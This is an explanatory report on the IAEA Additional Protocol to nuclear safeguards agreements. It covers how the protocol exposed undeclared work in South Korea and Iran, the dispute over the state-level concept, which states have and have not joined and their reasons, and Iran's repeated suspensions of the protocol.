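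The investigation lasted until 2008, when the agency reported no indication of undeclared material or activities in the country, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA South Korean Concerns Resolved* (2008). *Research on the IAEA State-Level Safeguards Approach in KAERI* records that South Korea received the broader conclusion for 2007 and that integrated safeguards began there on 1 July 2008. Integrated safeguards involve lighter routine inspections, and South Korea qualified for them within four years of admitting that it had broken its agreement.

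### How much was due to the protocol?

The Board's praise for the protocol was fair in the case of the laser experiments. South Korea had refused two requests to visit the centre when it was free to do so, and it disclosed the experiments once it had to make a declaration and expect inspectors. The 1975 agreement already required South Korea to report the uranium, but the protocol raised the risk of being caught if it didn't.

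The protocol contributed much less to the other findings. Inspectors had already taken the samples that revealed the plutonium work before the protocol was in force, and open sources led the agency to the chemical enrichment. The interviews with scientists depended on the government's cooperation. The agency already wanted to look at the centre, so it might eventually have exposed the laser work without a protocol, but it would have needed the government's permission or a special inspection.

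The wider powers contributed little to two other cases from those years. In February 2005 the Secretariat reported that Egypt, which had no protocol, had failed to declare uranium metal, small irradiation experiments and the design of a pilot plant, among other things. Libya disclosed a secret weapons programme in December 2003, after talks with the United States and Britain and before it had signed a protocol. It then gave inspectors more access than a protocol requires.

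The clearest example of a discovery on a protocol visit comes from Iran. The IAEA told its Board that inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations during complementary access that began in 2019.

The agency does not need a protocol to use satellite images, and it is buying many more of them, up from 1,768 in 2023 to more than 2,800 in 2025. The number of checks in the field stayed at around 3,000 a year. The 2025 figures come from Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). But inspectors cannot always tell from an image what is happening indoors. In 2019 the agency could see signs consistent with uranium enrichment at Yongbyon in North Korea, but without access it could not confirm what the buildings were for. The agency can learn where to look from satellites, published research and foreign intelligence,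 and a protocol gives it a right to go there if the state still honours it.

### The dispute over the state-level concept

Once the Secretariat was combining all this information to judge states as a whole, it wanted to plan inspections the same way. The older method set similar requirements for every facility of a given type, so a country with many ordinary reactors took up a lot of inspectors' time even if it had no obvious way to make a weapon from their fuel. Under the "state-level concept", the Secretariat would first work out how a particular state could obtain material for a bomb, then concentrate on the most worrying routes.

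The IAEA had begun assessing states individually in countries with the broader conclusion. When it moved to extend this approach to others, Russia and several other states objected that it was widening its powers without their consent. In the dispute, which ran from 2012 to 2015, critics complained that the Board had not approved the change. They feared that judging states individually would let political preferences into technical decisions, and that rival governments could influence inspections by supplying misleading intelligence.

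This revived the argument over Spain's proposal in 1995. Critics reasonably worried that if the Secretariat planned its work around hidden plants that a state without a protocol might have, it could end up pressing that state for information and visits it had never agreed to provide. The Secretariat also had a good case that it was choosing where to use existing powers, not acquiring new ones. The Board had already accepted that the agency should check whether declarations were complete, and INFCIRC/153 requires it to concentrate on material from which a state could readily make weapons.

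The Secretariat set out the concept in a report to the Board in 2013, then answered continuing objections in a longer Supplementary Document in 2014. The Secretariat promised that the concept would create no new rights or obligations for either side, and said the agency would not use it in place of a protocol to obtain wider access. The Board took note of the document in September 2014, and the General Conference welcomed the clarifications. This was enough for the work to continue, although taking note of a document is weaker than approving it.

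The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes the current method. Analysts map the routes a state could take to acquire weapon material, including diverting it from declared plants and using secret ones. They estimate how long each route would take and sort the routes into three groups: up to two years, two to five years, and five years or more. They give more attention to shorter routes and to those involving sensitive material, such as separated plutonium. They then choose from the measures that the state's agreements allow.

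A state with a power reactor but no declared plant for separating plutonium could divert used fuel to a secret one. Inspectors can check the fuel at the reactor under the comprehensive agreement. Analysts can look for signs of the secret plant in satellite images and trade data, and if the state has a protocol, inspectors can also use complementary access. Without a protocol, the analysis may identify the same danger, but inspectors have fewer ways to investigate it.

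The Secretariat has tried to make the results less dependent on individual judgement by using standard estimates of how long a hidden plant would take to process enough material for a weapon. Experts from the European Commission and 13 countries, including Russia, helped prepare these estimates. By mid-2025 the agency had applied the refined method in 45 states, all with the broader conclusion. The expected number of yearly visits stayed the same or fell in almost all of them.

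That record does not show the large increase in inspections that some feared, but it comes from the states least likely to object. The Secretariat is still adapting the refined method for states without the broader conclusion and for those without a protocol, where the arguments about consent are harder. Standard estimates also cannot settle the complaint about intelligence, because someone still has to decide whether a foreign government's information is reliable.

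### What the broader conclusion leaves uncertain

The broader conclusion concerns nuclear material, but a state can do important weapons work without using any. The protocol does not list weapon design among the activities to declare, so a state need not report a team that simulates an implosion on a computer or tests the explosives around a core of ordinary metal. The agency might learn of the work from another source, but analysts comparing the state's declarations with its fuel cycle could easily miss it.

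Even for nuclear material, finding no sign of undeclared work does not prove that there was none. The South Korean laser experiments needed only a few kilograms of uranium and remained secret for four years at a national research institute. By 2004 South Korea had also dismantled the laboratories that made its uranium metal, so inspectors could compare its account with surviving records but could not confirm how much metal the laboratories had produced.

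If inspectors find a violation, the Board and the Security Council decide how to respond. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, thinks this part of the system needs strengthening. His *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009) compares four cases that the Secretariat reported from 2003 onwards. The Board found Libya and Iran in non-compliance and reported both to the Security Council, in Libya's case "for information purposes only". It made no such finding about South Korea or Egypt, though Goldschmidt thinks both had plainly broken their agreements. He attributes the South Korean decision at least partly to politics, and says Iran exploited the inconsistency to challenge its own treatment.

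He proposes that the Board treat any special report on a state's safeguards failures as a report of non-compliance unless it explicitly states otherwise. He also wants the Security Council to adopt two binding resolutions in advance, without naming any country. The first would require a state in non-compliance that did not cooperate fully to suspend enrichment, plutonium separation and other sensitive work. The second would apply to a state that gave notice of leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty after being found in non-compliance. The Council would treat the notice as a threat to international peace, and the state would have to surrender the material and equipment it had received under safeguards.

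One objection is that the Secretariat might become reluctant to issue special reports if each one amounted to an accusation. Goldschmidt replies that the Secretariat could not risk covering up a possible secret programme. He also points to Libya, which faced no new penalties after its referral and soon had better relations with the United States. South Korea could have been treated similarly, and the proposed suspension would not have applied to it because it cooperated after its disclosure.

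Agreeing the rules in advance would make it harder for governments to protect a friendly state once it was caught. The five permanent members of the Security Council, any of which can veto a resolution, would also have to give up some of their freedom to decide each case on political grounds. And a government determined to build a bomb might still defy the Council, as North Korea did in 1993.

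## Which states have joined, which have not, and why?

By June 2026, at least 140 non-nuclear-weapon states, about three-quarters of the total, had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force. Most of the others have little or no nuclear industry. But the others also include Brazil, Argentina and Egypt, as well as Iran, North Korea and Syria, where the IAEA has had some of its strongest reasons to look for undeclared nuclear work.

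### How adherence grew

Australia was the first state to join. It signed its protocol on 23 September 1997, the day the Board approved its text, and the protocol took effect on 12 December, according to the IAEA's status list for the end of 2024, *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*. Jordan followed in July 1998 and Indonesia in September 1999. Cuba had argued alongside India and Pakistan that the protocol did not concern it, but later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and brought a protocol into force in June 2004.

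The largest group of states joined on 30 April 2004, when protocols took effect for all 15 members of the European Union. The 13 members without nuclear weapons shared one protocol, signed in September 1998, which could not take effect until all of them had ratified it. The 13 countries that have joined the Union since then have all acceded to the same protocol, most recently Croatia in 2017.

About 90 states had a protocol in force by the end of March 2009. The IAEA's list shows 86 entry-into-force dates up to then, but it gives only the current protocol's date for a few countries that already had an older one, such as the Czech Republic and the United Kingdom. Adding the next fifty or so states took almost 16 years.

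| Date | Protocols in force, all states | States with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 1997 | 1 | 1 |
| End of March 2009 | About 90 | About 85 |
| 31 December 2024 | 143 | 137 |
| 31 December 2025 | 144 | 138 |
| June 2026 | At least 146 | At least 140 |

The first column of totals includes the five nuclear-weapon states and India, whose protocols are more limited. The newest figures add Guinea and Somalia, which brought both agreements into force in 2026, as the European Union told the Board in June of that year.

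Counts of the states without a protocol in force also differ. In June 2025 the IAEA counted 47 among states with any type of safeguards agreement. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (2026), a yearly review of nuclear disarmament, lists 46 for the end of that year, though no protocol had taken effect in between. The Monitor leaves out North Korea, Israel and Pakistan but includes the Cook Islands and Niue, which are covered by New Zealand's agreement. Of the 46, 11 had signed a protocol, Sri Lanka had the Board's approval to sign one, and 34 had taken no steps towards one.

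Some signatories have been slow to bring the protocol into force. Thailand took 12 years after signing, Benin 14 and Timor-Leste almost 15. Kiribati signed in November 2004, and the protocol was still not in force there at the end of 2025. Kiribati has no nuclear industry, so the delay is probably due more to a shortage of officials and parliamentary time than to any objection to inspectors.

The Secretariat explains the agreements to such countries and advises them on how to conclude and implement them. In the year to June 2025, its staff visited Sierra Leone, which had signed but not ratified, and took part in events for Brunei, Guinea, Micronesia and the Solomon Islands. This work can help a willing government complete the process, but it has little effect on one that has decided to refuse.

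### The states with nuclear programmes that remain outside

In *Is the Additional Protocol ‘Optional’?* (NTI, 2011), John Carlson, formerly Australia's chief safeguards official, counted 62 non-nuclear-weapon states with significant nuclear activities. A state qualified if it had nuclear material in a facility or another regular place of use, or held more than the amount it could exempt from safeguards. By March 2011, 55 of the 62 had signed a protocol and 47 had one in force.

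Seven states had not signed: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela. Of these, only Algeria had signed by the end of 2025, and it had not ratified. Countries that had already signed made more progress. Morocco, Vietnam, Thailand and Serbia, which have all had research reactors, brought their protocols into force between 2011 and 2018.

The table lists the main hold-outs at the end of 2025, apart from North Korea, which has expelled inspectors and built nuclear weapons.

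| State | Nuclear activity | Position on the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Power reactors and enrichment technology | No step taken |
| Brazil | Power reactors, enrichment and a nuclear submarine project | No step taken |
| Egypt | Research reactors, with power reactors under construction | No step taken |
| Saudi Arabia | A first research reactor and plans for power reactors | No step taken |
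| Syria | A small research reactor and unresolved questions about past work | No step taken |
| Venezuela | A research reactor that shut down long ago | No step taken |
| Algeria | Two research reactors | Signed in February 2018 |
| Belarus | Two power reactors | Signed in November 2005 |
| Malaysia | A research reactor | Signed in November 2005 |
| Iran | A large enrichment programme | Signed in December 2003, not applied since February 2021 |

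None of the ten was among the countries the European Union congratulated on new protocols in June 2026. In September, the European Union (2026) was still urging Syria to conclude one.

### Brazil and Argentina

Brazil's main argument is about equality. It accepts that the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives five states a different status, but says those five have done too little to meet the treaty's requirement to disarm. At a treaty meeting in August 2023, it said proposals to widen this imbalance were "the wrong medicine for the ailments of the regime", according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024). It opposed both making the protocol compulsory and treating it as the standard for inspections under the treaty. Its 2008 national defence strategy had already ruled out accepting further restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament.

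The complaint has some basis, since only the nuclear-weapon states could choose among the protocol's measures. But refusal seems to have achieved little, since none of those five states has offered to disarm in return for Brazil's signature. South Africa, which had its own enrichment programme, also regards the protocol as voluntary, but it supports universal adherence and brought its own protocol into force in 2002.

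Under an unusual arrangement dating from the early 1990s, Brazil and Argentina also check each other's nuclear material through a joint body, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials. As neighbours, they have good reason to inspect each other thoroughly. The two countries, the joint agency and the IAEA are parties to a single comprehensive safeguards agreement. Both governments cite the arrangement as evidence of good faith, and it helped to end a rivalry in which each had run secret nuclear work.

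But the joint agency mainly accounts for declared material. It cannot fully replace the protocol because it lacks the protocol's access to undeclared places. The agreement Argentina and Brazil share also makes it awkward for either country to accept a protocol without the other, so an Argentine government willing to accept one has a reason to wait for Brazil.

Brazil's third concern is its nuclear-powered submarine. Once a state has made arrangements with the IAEA, INFCIRC/153 lets it remove nuclear material from normal safeguards for non-explosive military use, such as fuelling a ship's reactor. The Brazilian navy developed the country's centrifuges and wants to protect their design. A protocol would require Brazil to declare its centrifuge workshops, and the IAEA could ask to visit them.

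Managed access would let Brazil cover sensitive equipment, and Carlson thought some Brazilian officials did not properly understand this protection. They may have understood it but considered it inadequate, since inspectors might need to see the dimensions that the navy wants to hide.

A nuclear submarine project does not by itself prevent a country from having a protocol. Australia plans to acquire nuclear submarines and has had a protocol since 1997. But it intends to receive sealed reactors from its allies and does not plan to enrich uranium, so it has much less to protect from inspectors than Brazil does. In 2026, the IAEA was still consulting the states planning naval reactors about the arrangements their existing agreements require.

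### Egypt and the demand for disarmament first

Egypt has refused to join mainly because of Israel, which has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and is widely believed to have nuclear weapons. Egypt has long declined to take on more obligations while Israel keeps most of its nuclear work outside safeguards. In 2023 it told treaty members that linking the voluntary protocol to the treaty's obligations would be "an unacceptable breach" of the treaty's underlying bargain.

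Signing the Additional Protocol is one of the few concessions Egypt could offer in talks on a Middle East without nuclear weapons, so it has a reason to withhold its signature. But Israel has shown no sign of changing its nuclear policy in return, and Egypt's refusal prolongs the doubts that its reporting failures raised in 2005.

The wider argument is common in the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries. With some exceptions, its members want the protocol to remain voluntary. Iran argued in 2023 that non-nuclear-weapon states should not have to accept more commitments while the nuclear powers failed to meet theirs. Russia has its own protocol and wants other countries to join, but opposes making membership compulsory. That position has little downside for Russia and is welcome to countries that buy its reactors.

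Some refusals rest on less developed arguments. In January 2011 Bashar al-Assad, then Syria's president, said that nobody would agree to sign the protocol, although well over 100 states already had. He wrongly claimed that it allowed inspectors to check anything at any time. His government also had a motive to avoid visits, since the agency was already asking about the suspected reactor that Israel had bombed.

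Some other non-aligned countries support the protocol. The UAE Mission to the UN (2025) called ratifying and applying it "indispensable" in a speech that also endorsed the statements of the Non-Aligned Movement and the Arab Group. Indonesia described the protocol in 2023 as a critical part of efforts to prevent proliferation. Membership of these groups therefore does not by itself explain why a state refuses to join.

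### Why most states sign, and how suppliers add pressure

For a government with nothing to hide, an additional protocol is probably the strongest signal available that its nuclear programme is peaceful. Any government can promise not to build a bomb, but one that also gives inspectors a right to visit undeclared places at a day's notice runs a serious risk of being caught if it is lying. The signal is most valuable to a country with the industry to make weapons, such as Japan. A small island with no reactor gives up little by signing, and other governments learn little from it.

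As more countries have signed, refusal has also become a signal. In the NTI article, Carlson warned that other governments would conclude that the hold-outs "are worried about what the IAEA will find". That inference is weak for Brazil, which has given the same public reasons for many years and lets inspectors check its declared enrichment plants, but it was stronger for Assad's Syria.

Countries that sell nuclear technology can make the signal more valuable by asking for a protocol before they trade. Carlson complained in 2011 that they were not doing this. The Group of Eight leading industrial countries had endorsed the protocol as a condition of supply for several years, yet some members were considering nuclear contracts with countries that openly refused it, including Egypt. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had spent years trying to agree on a rule, but it decides by consensus, so any member,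 including Brazil or Argentina, could have blocked one.

Later in 2011, the group adopted a partial rule that its members should sell enrichment and reprocessing technology only to countries with a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force. A country without a protocol can still qualify in the meantime if it is working with the IAEA under an approved regional system for accounting for nuclear material. Brazil and Argentina meet this condition, so the group's two main hold-outs could accept the rule without signing a protocol.

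The rule covers the most dangerous technology, but few countries are trying to buy it and few are willing to sell it. The rule does not apply to ordinary power reactors or their fuel, which far more countries want, so Russia was free to sell Egypt the four reactors now under construction at El Dabaa.

Bilateral agreements can be stricter. Australia makes a protocol a condition for selling uranium to non-nuclear-weapon states. When the United States agreed to nuclear trade with the United Arab Emirates in 2009, it required a protocol to be in force before it would license exports. The Emirates had signed one that April, and it took effect in December 2010. But the agreement that the United States signed with Saudi Arabia in July 2026 does not require a protocol, according to Geo News' *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers* (2026).

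A buyer with several possible suppliers can also choose the least demanding one. Conditions of supply therefore work best when all the main sellers apply them, but competition for sales gives each seller a reason not to. These conditions have no effect on a state such as Iran, which already has its own enrichment technology.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect on 22 January 2021 and has 74 parties, discourages states from giving up their protocols. Any non-nuclear-armed party that had a protocol in force on that date must keep it or replace it with something at least as strong. A party that had none needs only a comprehensive agreement, so even governments willing to ban nuclear weapons altogether did not make the protocol compulsory for everyone.

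### Is the protocol really optional?

Carlson argues that it should not be. He starts from Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which non-nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards in accordance with the IAEA's Statute and "the Agency's safeguards system". That system has changed since the treaty took effect in 1970, when even INFCIRC/153 did not exist. By 2011 almost 90 per cent of the non-nuclear-weapon states with significant nuclear activities had signed a protocol. Carlson concludes that a comprehensive agreement and a protocol together had become the system the treaty refers to.

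He adds that the protocol contains no significant new commitments and only sets out how the agency is to check a promise states had already made. If a state still refused, the agency could use special inspections to seek similar information and access, though he thinks a standard procedure would work better.

The treaty's purpose supports his view, because the agency cannot give credible assurance that nothing is hidden in a state where it lacks the means to look. But Article III provides for safeguards "set forth in an agreement" that each state negotiates with the IAEA, which suggests that a state must consent to the details. Hans Blix and his successor as Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, accepted during the negotiations that a protocol was voluntary.

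The protocol grew out of the Part 2 measures, which the Secretariat had set apart because they needed new consent from states. That origin is also hard to reconcile with Carlson's claim that the protocol adds little.

Carlson's argument from practice has a similar difficulty, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, later practice can guide the interpretation of a treaty if it shows that the parties agree on what the treaty means. Brazil, Egypt and Iran have openly rejected his reading, and many states that signed the protocol, including South Africa and Russia, still call it voluntary. Wide membership shows that most governments think the protocol is worthwhile, but not that they think the treaty requires it. On the present evidence, a state does not breach the treaty merely by lacking a protocol.

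Diplomats have had the same argument over the texts they adopt at international meetings. The 2010 review of the treaty recorded that concluding a protocol is "the sovereign decision of any state". The IAEA's General Conference used almost the same words in 2023, and added that a protocol is a legal obligation once in force. It called the combination of a comprehensive agreement and a protocol "the enhanced verification standard for that State". The words "for that State" limit the standard to a state that has already joined.

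The European Union calls a comprehensive safeguards agreement combined with an additional protocol the current standard under Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran uses nearly the same phrase for a comprehensive agreement alone. A draft outcome for the 2022 review conference, recorded by Hiroshima for Global Peace, repeated that joining the protocol is a sovereign decision and encouraged more states to join, but the conference could not agree on a final document.

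The next review conference also ended without an agreed outcome, on 22 May 2026. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) points out that three conferences in a row had never failed before. The main dispute still open on the last day was over an American demand to criticise Iran's safeguards record. The protocol was not the final obstacle to agreement.

A related disagreement had arisen four days earlier over a paragraph on the right to peaceful nuclear energy. Australia, Japan and Britain wanted it to say that states must exercise this right in conformity with all the treaty's provisions, which would include the article on safeguards. Egypt, speaking for the Arab Group, objected that the draft already copied the treaty's words and that the change could make the right look conditional. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the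 Non-Proliferation* (2026), records the exchange. States that resist even a general reference to safeguards in that context are unlikely to accept that the treaty already obliges them to have a protocol.

After the conference, the European Union (2026) still saw a "growing call" for every state to join. The conference produced no agreed document, so the 2010 wording remains the last that a treaty review adopted by consensus.

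### The small quantities protocol

The Board faced the same problem of consent when it tried to correct the small quantities protocol, which reduces safeguards requirements for states with very little nuclear material and none in a nuclear facility.

The original version suspended the state's duty to send the IAEA a first report on all its nuclear material and the agency's right to inspect there. Inspectors therefore had no routine way to confirm that a state qualified for the lighter treatment. In September 2005 the Board decided that this was a weakness and approved a revised text that restored both.

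The decision did not change the protocols already in force. The Board could authorise the Director General to exchange letters with every state that had the old version, but each state still had to agree. A government could accept the new text, give up its small quantities protocol, or do nothing.

As of 30 June 2025, the IAEA counted 86 states using the revised version and 13 still using the original. Six states had amended or given up an old protocol in the previous year. Saudi Arabia, one of the six, is now subject to the full procedures of its comprehensive agreement.

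This campaign asked less of governments than the Model Additional Protocol does. It restored procedures already in the comprehensive agreement, and it did so through an exchange of letters, which is usually simpler than a new treaty. The agency also put some pressure on states that did not respond by withholding its yearly conclusions about them. Even so, 13 states had still not made the change almost 20 years after the Board's decision.

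The Board could correct the standard text of the small quantities protocol in a single meeting, but it then had to renegotiate the protocol with one state after another because the original had no equivalent of Article 16 of the Model Additional Protocol.

### Are the missing states the ones that matter most?

The 34 states that had taken no step toward adopting an Additional Protocol by the end of 2025 include the Bahamas, Bhutan, San Marino and Tuvalu. A protocol in these countries would be useful for completeness and might help if someone tried to use their territory for illicit trade, but none of them has the industry to make material for nuclear weapons.

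States that have broken their safeguards agreements are less likely to have a protocol in force. The Board has found six states in non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Half of them have no protocol in force, compared with about a quarter of all countries without nuclear weapons. Six cases are too few for a reliable statistical comparison, but the history of the other three also suggests that violators tend to avoid the protocol.

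Romania joined after the fall of the government responsible for its violation. Libya signed in March 2004, about three months after giving up its weapons programme, and its protocol took effect in August 2006. Iraq's took effect in October 2012, nine years after an invasion removed Saddam Hussein. All three states accepted wider inspections after their programmes had ended, so inspections under the protocol could help confirm the change but had not uncovered the original violations.

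The protocol's reliance on consent is a predictable weakness, because a government that is hiding nuclear work has the most to lose from giving inspectors more access and will often refuse if it legally can. States may also refuse for other reasons, as Brazil's case shows, so the absence of a protocol is poor evidence of a secret programme.

The protocol is still useful in countries without a record of violations. Japan, Germany and Canada have the skills and industry to build nuclear weapons if a future government chose to, and inspectors already have wider powers there. Joining can also expose work that one part of a state is doing without the government's knowledge. South Korea signed in 1999, the year before the laser experiments that its government said it had not known about.

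Syria may now follow Libya and Iraq in adopting a protocol. Since Assad fell in December 2024, the new government has admitted inspectors and begun excavating at Deir Ezzor, where the suspected reactor stood. On 17 July 2026 it declared nuclear material at a site the agency had not known about. In August Syria and the agency agreed on further steps, according to Syria's state news agency (Hadawe, 2026, *Syria, IAEA agree on steps to resolve outstanding safeguards issues*). Syria has done all this under its existing safeguards agreement, without a protocol.

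## What happens when a state suspends the protocol or negotiates a substitute?

Iran signed an additional protocol in December 2003 but has never ratified it. It has applied the protocol twice, for a little over seven years in all, and stopped both times during a dispute with other governments, while inspectors still had unanswered questions about its past nuclear work. Saudi Arabia has never signed a protocol, and in 2026 it negotiated a narrower set of inspection rights with the United States instead.

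| Period | Iran's position | What inspectors could do |
|---|---|---|
| December 2003 to February 2006 | Applied the protocol voluntarily | Make short-notice visits beyond declared plants |
| February 2006 to January 2016 | Applied only its comprehensive agreement | Inspect declared plants |
| January 2016 to February 2021 | Applied the protocol provisionally, with extra monitoring under the nuclear deal | Make short-notice visits and monitor centrifuge workshops and uranium production |
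| February 2021 to June 2025 | Applied only its comprehensive agreement | Inspect declared plants |
| Since June 2025 | Suspended cooperation, with its comprehensive agreement still in force | Inspect very little, and none of the bombed sites |

### Iran applies the protocol and stops, 2003 to 2006

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that the government was building a large enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors then asked to take samples at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran where Iran had secretly tested centrifuges. Iran refused for months and renovated the building before letting them in, but they still found traces of highly enriched uranium. CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts* dates the discovery to August 2003. Iran blamed contaminated equipment bought abroad, and the agency later found that this explained most of the traces.

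In September 2003 the Board called on Iran to sign a protocol and to start acting in accordance with it immediately. Iran agreed on 21 October in a joint statement with the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany, and also promised to suspend enrichment. The three governments offered talks and easier access to modern technology, and Iran hoped to keep its case away from the Security Council. Iran signed the protocol on 18 December and sent its first declaration in May 2004.

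For about two years, inspectors could visit workshops and other places in Iran that were not open to them under the comprehensive agreement. Iran also let them into parts of the Parchin military complex in 2005, as a goodwill gesture outside the protocol.

The arrangement with the Europeans broke down in 2005. Iran restarted uranium conversion in August, and in September the Board found it in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. In November the Iranian parliament passed a law requiring the government to end its voluntary measures if the Board sent the case to the Security Council. The Board voted to do so on 4 February 2006. Two days later, Iran told the agency it would no longer apply the protocol.

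Under the November law, a vote against Iran would end the agency's wider powers there. Governments on the Board knew this in advance and had to weigh that loss against the need to respond to a violation. They would not have faced this choice if Iran had been bound by an agreement it could not easily leave.

In March 2007 Iran also stopped applying the rule on early design information, which it had accepted in 2003 as the last state with significant nuclear activities to do so. It went back to the old 180-day deadline, and the agency replied that a state cannot change its Subsidiary Arrangements alone. In September 2009 Iran disclosed that it was building a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, shortly before the American, British and French leaders exposed it. Under the rule on early design information, Iran should have told the agency when it decided to build the plant.

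### The nuclear deal brings the protocol back

On 14 July 2015 Iran agreed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with six powers, exchanging limits on its nuclear programme for relief from sanctions. Iran was to apply the protocol provisionally once the main limits and the sanctions relief took effect, which happened on 16 January 2016. It was to seek ratification from its parliament by October 2023, eight years after governments formally adopted the deal, and the United States was to ask Congress to end sanctions permanently at the same point. This schedule let each side see whether the other complied before making its more lasting commitment.

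The deal went further than the protocol in some respects. Inspectors could monitor the production of centrifuge rotors and bellows for 20 years, and of uranium ore concentrate for 25. Unlike the Model Additional Protocol, the deal also set a procedure with deadlines for resolving disputes over undeclared sites. If Iran and the agency could not settle a request within 14 days, a commission of the parties had seven more days to decide what Iran should do, with five of its eight votes enough for a decision. Iran then had three days to comply.

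President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the agency had been reporting that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. Iran began exceeding those limits a year later but continued to apply the protocol for almost two more years, so inspectors kept the wider access they had gained through the deal while it was collapsing.

### Seven months to reach two sites

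The main test of the protocol in Iran came in this period. In early 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran. Israel shared material with the agency, which compared it with its own information and began asking about several places Iran had never declared. In February 2019 inspectors took samples at one of them, a warehouse at Turquzabad, and found particles of man-made uranium.

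In January 2020 the agency asked for access to two more locations. It suspected that Iran had processed uranium ore at one in 2003 and tested conventional explosives at the other. Iran refused, arguing that the agency was relying on Israeli allegations about the past and that the Board had already closed its inquiry into Iran's earlier weapons work in December 2015.

The objection to the source of the information deserved an answer, since a hostile government can forge documents. But the protocol lets the agency pursue any question about whether a declaration is complete, wherever the question came from, and sampling can test whether an allegation is true. The Board's 2015 decision dealt with what the agency knew at the time, so it could not excuse nuclear material that Iran had never reported.

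On 19 June 2020 the Board voted 25 to 2 to call on Iran to grant access. Russia and China voted against, and seven members abstained. Iran agreed to grant access when Director General Rafael Grossi visited Tehran in late August. Inspectors took samples at both places by the end of September and again found man-made uranium.

The procedure was designed for 24 hours' notice but had taken more than seven months. Buildings at the suspected ore-processing site had been gone since 2004, and satellite images of the other site showed work from July 2019 that looked like an attempt to clean up. The samples were still informative because uranium particles are hard to remove. Inspectors looking for documents or electronic equipment could not have counted on finding anything after such a delay.

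### What inspectors lost in February 2021

In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's former weapons programme. Parliament responded within days with a law ordering the government to stop applying the protocol unless sanctions were lifted. According to CNN, Iran notified the agency on 15 February 2021 that it would stop on 23 February. Grossi flew to Tehran and secured what both sides described as a three-month arrangement for continued monitoring.

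Under that arrangement, cameras kept running at certain places, but Iran kept the recordings and would hand them over only if it obtained sanctions relief. It never handed over the full set. In June 2022, after the Board passed a resolution criticizing it, Iran removed 27 cameras and other monitoring equipment that the agency had installed under the nuclear deal.

Inspectors could still enter the declared enrichment plants and measure the uranium there, but they could no longer visit undeclared places at short notice. Iran stopped updating its protocol declarations and again abandoned the early-reporting rule. The agency lost track of how many centrifuges and key components Iran was making and how much ore concentrate it was producing.

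Those gaps are serious because a secret enrichment plant needs centrifuges and uranium. While inspectors were tracking centrifuges from the factory and uranium from the mine, Iran could not easily have diverted enough for a hidden plant without leaving a discrepancy. After 2021 the agency could report Iran's declared stock of enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram, but it had little basis for estimating how many centrifuges Iran might have stored elsewhere.

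### Provisional application and a protocol in force

While a state applies a protocol provisionally, inspectors have the same rights as they would if it were in force. The International Law Commission, the UN body that helps codify international law, concluded in 2021 that provisional application normally creates a binding obligation. The state therefore cannot ignore requests for access at will.

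Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can generally end provisional application of a treaty, without special grounds, by announcing that it does not intend to become a party. Iran has never made quite that announcement, so a lawyer could argue that it did not properly end provisional application of the protocol. In practice, the IAEA has treated the early-reporting rule as still binding and the protocol as something Iran has stopped applying, which suggests that the agency sees little to gain from that argument.

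A protocol in force is much harder to end lawfully. The model text has no withdrawal clause, and the protocol stays in force as long as the state's comprehensive safeguards agreement, which lasts while the state remains in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state acting alone would therefore normally have to leave the treaty, which requires giving the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and explaining the "extraordinary events" that had endangered its supreme interests. Leaving would end the safeguards agreement as well.

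The state and the agency can also agree to replace a protocol, as Britain and the agency did when Britain left the European Union's nuclear arrangements. Under Article 1, the safeguards agreement's clause on duration also applies to the protocol, since nothing in the protocol conflicts with it. This counts against the argument that a government can denounce the protocol separately because it is a separate treaty, though no state has yet tested the point.

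If Iran's parliament had ratified the protocol in 2016, the halt in 2021 would have been a clear breach, and the Board could have found Iran in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. That risk might have made Iran hesitate. But Iran might also have responded to a demand for immediate ratification by refusing or by leaving the treaty, so the demand would not necessarily have given inspectors more than the five years of access they had.

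### The strikes, and an agreement Iran cannot lawfully suspend

After Iran stopped applying the protocol, it still had to account for what the protocol visits had found. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance, largely because it had failed since 2019 to explain the uranium at undeclared sites. The comprehensive agreement required Iran to report that uranium, whether or not it applied the protocol.

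Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later bombed three nuclear facilities. On 2 July President Masoud Pezeshkian approved a law halting cooperation with the agency. This differed legally from the 2021 decision because Iran's comprehensive agreement, in force since 1974, gives it no right to suspend the agreement. On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany started the procedure for restoring UN sanctions. Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo in September on steps towards resuming inspections, but the sanctions came back late that month, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void in November.

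By then Iran was offering to apply the protocol again. Shortly before the war of 2026, Iran Daily's *Additional Protocol adoption tied to sanctions relief in potential US deal* reported that the foreign ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, was willing to apply it voluntarily in return for concessions, including sanctions relief. Araghchi had said much the same on American television. Baghaei treated access to the bombed sites as a separate matter that would need its own rules.

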